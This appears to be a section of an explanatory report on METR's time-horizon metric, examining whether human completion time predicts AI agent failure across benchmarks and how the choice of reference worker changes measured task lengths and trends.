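The most puzzling exception is SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 real freelance programming jobs worth over a million dollars in total. In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, the success of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs did not correlate significantly with their price, although better-paid jobs would be expected to take longer and therefore be harder. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as HCAST tasks. In January 2026, Kwa wrote for METR that he still did not know why.

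SWE-Lancer contradicts the link between time and difficulty only if a job's price is a good measure of the time it takes. Kwa thinks price should be a decent measure, but clients may also pay more for urgent work or rare skills, and a fixed price doesn't change with how long the job takes. Timing developers on a few dozen of these jobs would show whether price is a poor measure of time or time is a poor measure of difficulty.

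Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 per cent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. One explanation is that a person can skip to the relevant part, so the video's length is not the time they need to answer. METR also suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

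Elsewhere, human time may predict difficulty because longer tasks have more steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will complete about 60 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 8 per cent of fifty-step tasks. On METR's software tasks, doubling the human time multiplies a typical model's odds of failure by about 1.8. The relationship is stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where METR suspects that the long problems are also harder in other ways.

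Human time can also predict failures less well as models improve. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures fairly well but those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, there are few failures to predict.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a collection of long tasks that agents carry out on a computer, compares predicted human times with agents' performance. Of the tasks predicted to take over two hours, 76 per cent were hard for agents, compared with 57 per cent of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 44 per cent of those under 30 minutes. A short human time therefore does not reliably mean that a task is easy for agents. Many of the hard short tasks depend on precise timing or on checking what is on the screen, which people find easy. The paper contrasts these results with METR's finding that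 success depends mainly on human time.

In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), six people and an AI agent did 84 tasks in text-based computer programs. The tasks people often failed were not clearly the ones the agent failed (a rank correlation of 0.35, with a margin of error that includes zero). The time people took was more strongly correlated with how much reasoning the agent produced (0.62, with a range from 0.20 to 0.75). The ranges overlap, so the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea that a task that takes people longer can require more work from an agent without making it more likely to fail.

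### Whose time counts

METR's task lengths are times for skilled professionals who are new to the project, and Kwa grants that top engineers would be faster. How the task lengths would change for top engineers depends on where they save time. The table shows three possibilities for tasks that take professionals new to the project 15, 60 and 240 minutes.

| Reference person | Short task | Medium task | Long task |
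|---|---|---|---|
| Professional new to the project | 15 | 60 | 240 |
| Someone twice as fast on everything | 7.5 | 30 | 120 |
| Someone who saves a larger share on longer tasks | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Someone who saves 12 minutes of learning the code | 3 | 48 | 228 |

All four people would put the tasks in the same order. Someone twice as fast on everything halves each task's length, and therefore each time horizon, but each task is still four times as long as the one before. If someone saves a larger share of the time on longer tasks, each task may be only twice as long as the one before, and an agent whose horizon moves from the short task to the long one gains two doublings instead of four. If someone saves the same amount of time on every task, that agent gains more than six doublings, mostly at the short end.

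Witkin expects specialists to save most on long tasks. METR's few timings of people who already knew the code look more like a fixed saving. Three issues in METR's own code took the maintainers five minutes each, and took baseliners 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's solution needed changes. The maintainers were 14 to 19 times as fast on the five-minute issues, but less than six times as fast on the 20-minute one. These timings reflect familiarity with a project, though, and greater general skill might still save more on long tasks.

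Changing the reference person may have changed a measured trend. The estimated times in SWE-bench Verified are for engineers who already know the code a little, not for newcomers. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the 50% time horizon rose sixfold on METR's tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes, but 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.8 to 51 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think the short times for easy issues help explain the difference, although the tasks differ too.

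On METR's own issues, baseliners' times predicted the models' success better than maintainers' times did. The easiest issue for the maintainers, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. The models failed it in all of about 30 runs, which is less surprising given that a baseliner needed an hour and a half. But baseliners often struggled because they did not know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code. There were only a handful of issues, so the agreement between baseliners' times and models' results could be a coincidence.

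The reference person matters even more when one compares agents with people directly. An informal forum analysis fitted success curves to METR's baseliners and to AI models, then calculated the task length below which each model was more reliable than people. For Claude Opus 4.5, that length was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the two fitted curves were almost parallel and crossed far beyond the length of any real task.

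The analysis then assumed that better-motivated people would complete 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 per cent that the baseliners' curve predicts. This lowered the crossing point to 36 minutes. METR's 50% time horizon for the same model, 4 hours 49 minutes, would not change, because it depends on how long successful people took, and the assumption changes only how many succeed.
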